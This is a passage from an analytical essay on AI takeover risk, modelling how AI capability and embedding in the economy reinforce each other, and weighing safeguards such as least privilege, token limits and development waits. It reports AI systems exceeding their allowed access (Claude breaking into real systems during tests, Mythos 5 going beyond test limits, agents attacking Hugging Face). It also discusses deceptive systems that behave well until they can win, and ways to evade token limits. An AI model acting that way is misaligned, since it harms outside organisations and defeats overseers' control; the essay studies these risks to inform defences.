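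Burtsev simulated both situations. Three companies that shared most of what they learned, each below the threshold on its own, took 2.8 years to get from a milestone representing human-level AI to one representing superintelligence. Three companies that shared little, with the leader exactly at the threshold, took 6.1 years despite putting more effort into research. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the years are not forecasts.

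The result means METR could study every AI company separately, find each below the threshold, and still miss a loop that runs between them. How much the companies learn from one another is unknown. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that the company thinks this learning matters.

### Would research run out of chips?

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems could do the work of expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

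Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems might become dramatically more capable without better chips, in response to sceptics who often ask whether AI could design such chips fast enough. This argument works only if extra thinking can replace some of the experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether researchers can substitute for chips in AI research. If the two are *substitutes*, more researchers can get by with fewer experiments by choosing them better. If they are *complements*, the extra researchers end up waiting for chips, and total research effort reaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. In that case, software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if algorithms improved themselves so strongly that a constant number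 of human researchers would also have been enough. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

One study used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test whether companies used more computing power per employee when it became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor was 2.58, and a value above 1 means the two are substitutes. When the analysis instead counted how many experiments a company could afford at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies almost perfect complements. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper but the largest models grew even faster, so a full-size experiment became more expensive.

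The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. The second ratio of research to training compute is 27 times the first, which is a large gap even though the two sources may define research differently.

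Chan and colleagues doubt that experiments have to be full-size. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. Cunningham and colleagues add that today's algorithms may work best at large scale because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that suited that growth. A company with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for different algorithms. Both replies are plausible, but neither has much evidence.

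According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz considers this a sign that full self-improvement could be less than a year away if present trends continue. But Anthropic's supply of chips is still growing quickly, so the finding is better evidence about the next year than about what would happen if that supply stopped growing.

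### How fast could it get?

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term *intelligence explosion* for capability that goes to infinity in a finite time. No real quantity does that, but a curve heading that way might describe part of the process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that even such a curve is unlikely, because each trip round the loop would have to take less time than the last, with the time shrinking towards zero.

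One of Ord's examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they also work twice as fast and make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the speed would be infinite. If no doubling can take less than three months, the speed never becomes infinite, and growth settles at four doublings a year, a 16-fold annual gain. Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote is the default outcome if such a loop takes off.

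The same limit affects a widely noticed type of forecast. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all AI research, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The ninth doubling would then take about two weeks, but they note that training a leading model can take three months or more. The forecast therefore depends on most of the later gains coming from improvements to existing models or from much faster training, and they say it is unclear how far either can go.

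Another of Ord's reservations is that such models usually measure how efficiently AI systems run, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Modelling growth in intelligence would require a way to measure it, and researchers don't agree on one.

### Temporary spurts

The elasticities can also change, so a loop may cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of building a model more than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 100 to 55, but making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total only to just over 50. Progress is rapid at first and then almost stops, unless AI learns to improve the other process as well.

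Some methods also have a natural ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

A METR experiment shows what the end of a spurt might look like. An agent trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but its gains roughly levelled off once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors could keep making improvements for about $2,500 per further 1%. This is one task and one agent run, but agents also slowed down sooner than people in tests by Liu and colleagues.

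A spurt can still bring later milestones forward after it ends. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it before the human-level milestone. AI reaches that milestone after 13 years instead of 24, and the superintelligence milestone after 25 years instead of 96. A new approach to building AI could also open up more easy improvements and start another spurt.

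### Acceleration in narrow skills

The loop through algorithms requires only the skills that improve algorithms, such as coding, optimising and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* capabilities and distinguish them from the *broad* ones that raise economic output. The narrow skills could accelerate while broad skills, such as running a shop or advising a minister, improved only at the old rate. Broad skills would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them about as strongly as before.

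We have good reason to expect a gap because the narrow skills are mostly ones where an agent can quickly check its own work. Chan and colleagues point out that real-world feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive. In *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) therefore rejects the common inference that AI would surpass humans in every domain shortly after AI research is automated.

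The gap might also close suddenly. A system that is only good at AI research could discover a way for models to learn new work from a few examples, and models with this ability could pick up broad skills quickly once companies used them. Cunningham and colleagues think such spillovers are possible, but that an acceleration in narrow skills is more likely in the near term.

If only narrow skills accelerate, AI adds little to most firms' output, y stays small, and customers' money contributes little to the loop. In Davidson's terms, the result would be a capability takeoff without an impact takeoff.

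## What does the feedback do to the trade-off between capability and embedding?

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still matter for takeover. The trade-off curve is a finite distance from where the world is now, so a loop that adds some capability and embedding before it stops may add enough to reach the curve.

The trade-off curve *tilts* if it shows the stand-alone capability that AI systems need, because embedding gives them both control over things people depend on and access that makes them more capable. The world's position moves along a *path*, because embedding raises effective capability and people give more work to more capable systems. The whole curve *shifts* when human opposition becomes stronger or weaker.

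### A stable loop that reaches the curve

We can combine the two earlier worked examples. Each unit is again a factor of ten, and AI systems could overpower human opposition once effective capability and embedding add up to 10. Suppose a model has a stand-alone capability C₀ of 3 and would have an embedding E₀ of 2 if capability didn't affect it. These add up to 5, so the gap seems to be five units, or a factor of 100,000.

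Now let each unit of embedding add a = 0.5 to effective capability, and each unit of effective capability add b = 0.5 to embedding:

C = 3 + 0.5E and E = 2 + 0.5C.

The solution is C ≈ 5.33 and E ≈ 4.67, which add up to 10. The gap has closed, although the loop gain, ab, is only 0.25. The table shows the path to this solution. In each round, the system first gets the access its current embedding supplies, and then firms respond to what it can do.

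| Round | Effective capability | Embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 4.63 | 9.88 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 4.66 | 9.97 |
| Limit | 5.33 | 4.67 | 10 |

Each round adds less than the one before, so someone watching for acceleration would see growth slow all the way to the threshold. The equations do not determine how long a round takes. Access can arrive in minutes, while firms may need years to respond to it.

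Neither link alone would produce this result. The sum would be 6 if access raised capability but capability had no effect on embedding, and 6.5 if capability affected embedding but access did not raise capability.

The tilt and the path partly describe the same gain. If the vertical axis shows effective capability, the curve stays still and the world's position moves up and to the right. If it shows stand-alone capability, the position moves only to the right, because the weights have not changed, but the curve is now the steeper line from the static example, C₀ = 10 − 1.5E. At an embedding of 4.67, that line has a height of 3, the model's stand-alone capability, so both graphs give the same answer. Using the steeper line and also moving the position up would count access twice.

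A new model moves the position further than its test scores suggest. One more unit of stand-alone capability raises the sum by

(1 + b) ÷ (1 − ab) = 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2 units,

because firms give the better model more work and the work brings more access.

### How fragile is the result?

The example was built to make the sum exactly 10, and small changes to a and b change the sum a lot.

| a | b | Loop gain | Sum | Distance from the threshold |
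|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 7.7 | About 215 times short |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 7.3 | About 460 times short |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 8.3 | About 46 times short |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 10 | At the threshold |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 11.6 | About 36 times past |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 12.5 | About 320 times past |

If b is 0.5 and a lies anywhere in the range that AISI's hacking tests suggest, the same model could fall short of the threshold by a factor of more than 200 or be well past it. The value of b is even less certain, because revenue is a poor measure of embedding, and slow adoption outside the AI companies could keep b low for years. The example shows that a stable loop can cross the threshold, but it gives no reason to think the real one will.

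### Competition and dependence

Competition makes b larger. A bank that would otherwise test an AI system for a year may deploy it after a month if a rival has used one to cut fees. Stix and colleagues think "winner takes all" contests could push even careful organisations to widen their systems' permissions. Amodei (2026) likewise warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

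Amodei also describes a force in the other direction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. This is a chief executive's own recollection, and his company benefits from the story. The effect may still be real for practices that are cheap to copy, but keeping a profitable system out of a bank's payments costs money every day.

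A slow takeover could happen only if competition were strong enough to keep people deploying the systems despite the failures they would see along the way. A sudden takeover by one very capable system doesn't require strong competition.

Dependence makes these increases hard to reverse. Suppose the world in the example has reached the threshold, and a government orders firms to replace the model with one that is one unit less capable. If firms also took back the work they had given the better model, the sum of effective capability and embedding would fall by 2. But if their experienced staff have left and embedding stays at 4.67, effective capability falls to 2 + 0.5 × 4.67 ≈ 4.33, and the sum falls by only 1, to 9.

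Going slowly does not change where these equations settle. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the same endpoint on a slow path as on a fast one. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they put the point of no return at the moment when some collection of AIs could take the planet's resources for itself.

The argument assumes that humans cannot improve themselves fast enough to keep up indefinitely. That is probably true of unaided humans. But extra years give people time to strengthen their defences, including with AI systems they have reason to trust, and the slow path is safer if those defences keep pace.

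### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues' "state of vulnerability" resembles the region beyond the trade-off curve, but it is larger. It includes systems that could obtain the missing resources or permissions on their own, so it starts before the curve. It also covers disasters short of takeover, which people could contain, though with heavy losses.

They describe two routes into this state. On the human-led route, people give an advanced system high-stakes work because they misjudge it, want the benefits despite the risk, or fear falling behind. On the AI-led route, the system gets around its limits, perhaps by exploiting a security flaw to reach resources nobody meant it to have. Both would appear in the example as a rise in embedding or access. People can still refuse the next step on the human-led route, but they can't do so on the AI-led route until they notice what is happening.

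Stix and colleagues argue that most paths from this state eventually lead to loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which a system fails without having the wrong goals. In their example, early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when asked about a very rare string of characters. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could prove in advance that an AI system would never malfunction.

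The chance that a trigger eventually occurs depends heavily on whether the yearly chance falls over time. If it stays at 1%, the cumulative chance is about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the cumulative chance never passes about 2%. Stix and colleagues doubt that the risk would fade like this, because every new system and every added permission changes it, and they call each deployment "a roll of the dice". Their case would be stronger with evidence about how fast safeguards improve.

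Pure malfunction also gives less reason to expect takeover than to expect loss of control in their broader sense. A faulty system could black out a region. But to seize and keep power, AI systems would have to act together for a long time against people trying to stop them, and a random fault is unlikely to produce that.

### What defenders gain

Human opposition can also change. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

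One recent search shows what such tools can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and in four cases it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three in a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. It then discovered that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and in August it found the fourth, from January.

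Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would have needed about 380 working years.

Without AI, nobody could have made that check. But the check relied on one version of Claude to find misbehaviour by others, and models from the same family may share blind spots, as the agents in Anthropic's office shop did. The search also came after the damage. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, which would be far too long in an attempt to seize power.

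In the worked example, a new model with ten times the stand-alone capability raises the AI systems' sum by 2 units, because embedding grows too. Human opposition would have to become a hundred times stronger to keep the same distance, so defences that improve only as fast as the model's stand-alone capability fall behind.

That calculation puts every AI system on the same side. But if the systems guarding banks and power grids stay loyal to people in a crisis, their capability and access increase R, the human side of the equation. If they are copies of the attacking model and share its aims, the same deployment counts against people. Whether defensive AI raises or lowers the danger therefore depends more on which side it supports than on how capable it is.

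### Rival systems and early warnings

AI systems from different companies might not act together. Suppose five companies' models each hold a fifth of the embedding in the example. Each group's embedding is then lower by 0.7, and the lost access lowers its effective capability by another 0.35. The sum for each group is about 8.95, a factor of about 11 below the threshold, and each group might also face resistance from the other four.

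There is better evidence of cooperation among one company's agents. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. This is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's and Google's systems would cooperate with each other. In business simulations, models have both formed cartels and broken truces, so I would not rely on rivalry to prevent cooperation if both sides stood to gain.

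Using AI systems also reveals their faults, often while the stakes are low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed in ways that affected real people or organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

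The response to the summer's incidents went beyond one testing rule. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. In terms of the example, visible failures reduced access and delayed the next rise in stand-alone capability.

This protection works only against faults that appear early. Mythos 5 acted openly enough for testers to catch it. A system that behaved well until it was likely to win would give people no reason to reduce its access, and its good record would encourage them to extend it. In a quantitative model of this contest by the research group EleutherAI, people could plausibly either keep or lose control, and a failure would be smooth but not necessarily slow.

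### When could AI systems do without people?

A takeover could fail even after appearing to succeed if the AI systems still needed people to repair power stations and make chips. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's blog, defines three milestones that help identify when this dependence would end. Each is based on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people, or all the AI systems, disappeared from it.

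| Milestone | Definition | Chips, power and the rest of AI production at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Removing all the people no longer stops output completely | AI systems could keep some production going alone |
| Parity | Removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people | People still help a lot, but AI systems matter more |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | People only get in the way |

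Modern farming has not reached adequacy. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people to run the machines. Chess has reached supremacy, because a person can't improve on a chess program's moves.

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may have passed it, though probably nobody would notice, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely manage alone. She expects parity in research perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Production would reach the milestones later because AI systems would first have to learn many physical skills and then have enough robots to use them.

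The milestones distinguish people's dependence on AI from AI's dependence on people, which the word "embedding" can blur. AI may still need people long after people become unable to do without it. During that period, AI systems that had seized power would have to pay, deceive or threaten people to keep them working. Workers would have some leverage because they could strike or damage equipment, but people have often kept working for rulers they hated.

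AI systems that were merely adequate at production might still be able to survive without people, though at a much smaller scale. Suppose a fifth of all AI chips wear out each year, and factories normally make new chips equal to 40% of the existing stock each year. If the AI systems could keep only 5% of that output going, they would add 2% of the original stock a year. The stock would shrink until yearly losses fell to that same 2%, which would happen at a tenth of its original size. This assumes that every other part of the supply chain, such as mining and electricity, kept up as well.

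Slow physical work therefore delays the point at which AI systems could do without human help. It offers less protection against a takeover that keeps people at their jobs, and little against a feedback loop that runs through software. Cotra thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would depend on a fully automated military and AI systems could take over easily if they wanted to.

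### Which measures weaken which link?

*Least privilege*, the rule that a system gets only the permissions its task requires, mainly reduces *a*, the capability that each unit of embedding adds. A hospital's scheduling agent can schedule every appointment without being able to start programs on the hospital's servers. Stix and colleagues advise asking first whether the task needs a given tool at all, and then restricting what the system may do with it. Removing the tool is safer than forbidding its misuse, as long as someone checks that it is gone. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, for example, Claude had access that its instructions ruled out and that the testers assumed it lacked.

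A limit on computing power per task also reduces *a*. A limit below 30 million tokens would have kept every model in AISI's tests from completing the attack on the simulated company network. An agent that can leave notes for later sessions might get around the limit by splitting the attack between them. The limit would also need regular tightening, because newer models do more with the same number of tokens.

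Adoption is the link that b describes. Governments can slow it by keeping AI out of some work, and Stix and colleagues would rule out giving a system direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. A firm can make embedding shallower without using AI less by keeping enough trained staff to take its work back.

A waiting period affects the development of the next model. Amodei proposes a law barring a much stronger model from helping to build its successor for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait, which may grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

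At a moderate pace of development, a short wait before using a new model changes little. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each makes research 20% faster than the last. The company can keep using the older model during the wait, so it would lose about an eighth of the extra 20% by waiting 14 days, and three quarters by waiting 90 days.

The wait would matter more if development became very fast. Even if each model could build its successor overnight, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait acts like the minimum doubling time in Ord's example, which turns runaway growth into fast but steady growth. It does not limit how widely firms deploy the models they already have, and a company that waited while its competitors did not could lose its lead.

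The table applies such measures to the worked example. The sizes of the changes are assumptions.

| Measure | Change in the example | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Tighter permissions and token limits | a falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 8 |
| Slower adoption of AI in critical work | b falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 7.7 |
| Both of these | a and b both fall to 0.25 | 6.7 |
| A wait that holds back a model one unit more capable | C₀ stays at 3 for longer instead of rising to 4 | 10 instead of 12 |

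Halving either link provides a margin of roughly a hundredfold or more without making the model less capable. But Stix and colleagues point out that the restrictions also make AI systems less useful, so pressure to loosen them will grow as the systems improve.

### What METR's low-risk finding assumes

Outside reviewers recently assessed the danger from the current combination of capability and access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

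The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

"Limited capabilities" could mean that a model is unable to carry out a catastrophic plan with any realistic amount of computing power, tools and time, in which case the finding would still hold if firms deployed the model much more widely. It could also mean only that the model was unable to do so with the access it had in July, so the finding would depend on that access. The second reading is a real possibility, because a larger token budget alone let models complete much longer tasks in AISI's hacking tests.

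Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers internal and external use separately, and treats catastrophic harm from most kinds of misalignment as less likely in external use. The limitations it lists include the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, caused no catastrophe in AISI's test, but it affected real people because testers had given it a way to reach them.

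In the worked example, if an outside cause such as a government subsidy adds one unit of embedding, the sum rises by 2 without any change to the model. A finding that was correct in July could therefore be wrong the following year even if Anthropic released nothing new.

New models will also arrive. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead.

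A finding of this kind would be easier to use if it stated the access it assumed, including the tokens per task, the number of copies working together, the tools and accounts, and how quickly someone would notice misuse. A bank that gave the same model ten times the tokens and a login to its payments system would then know that the finding did not apply to it.
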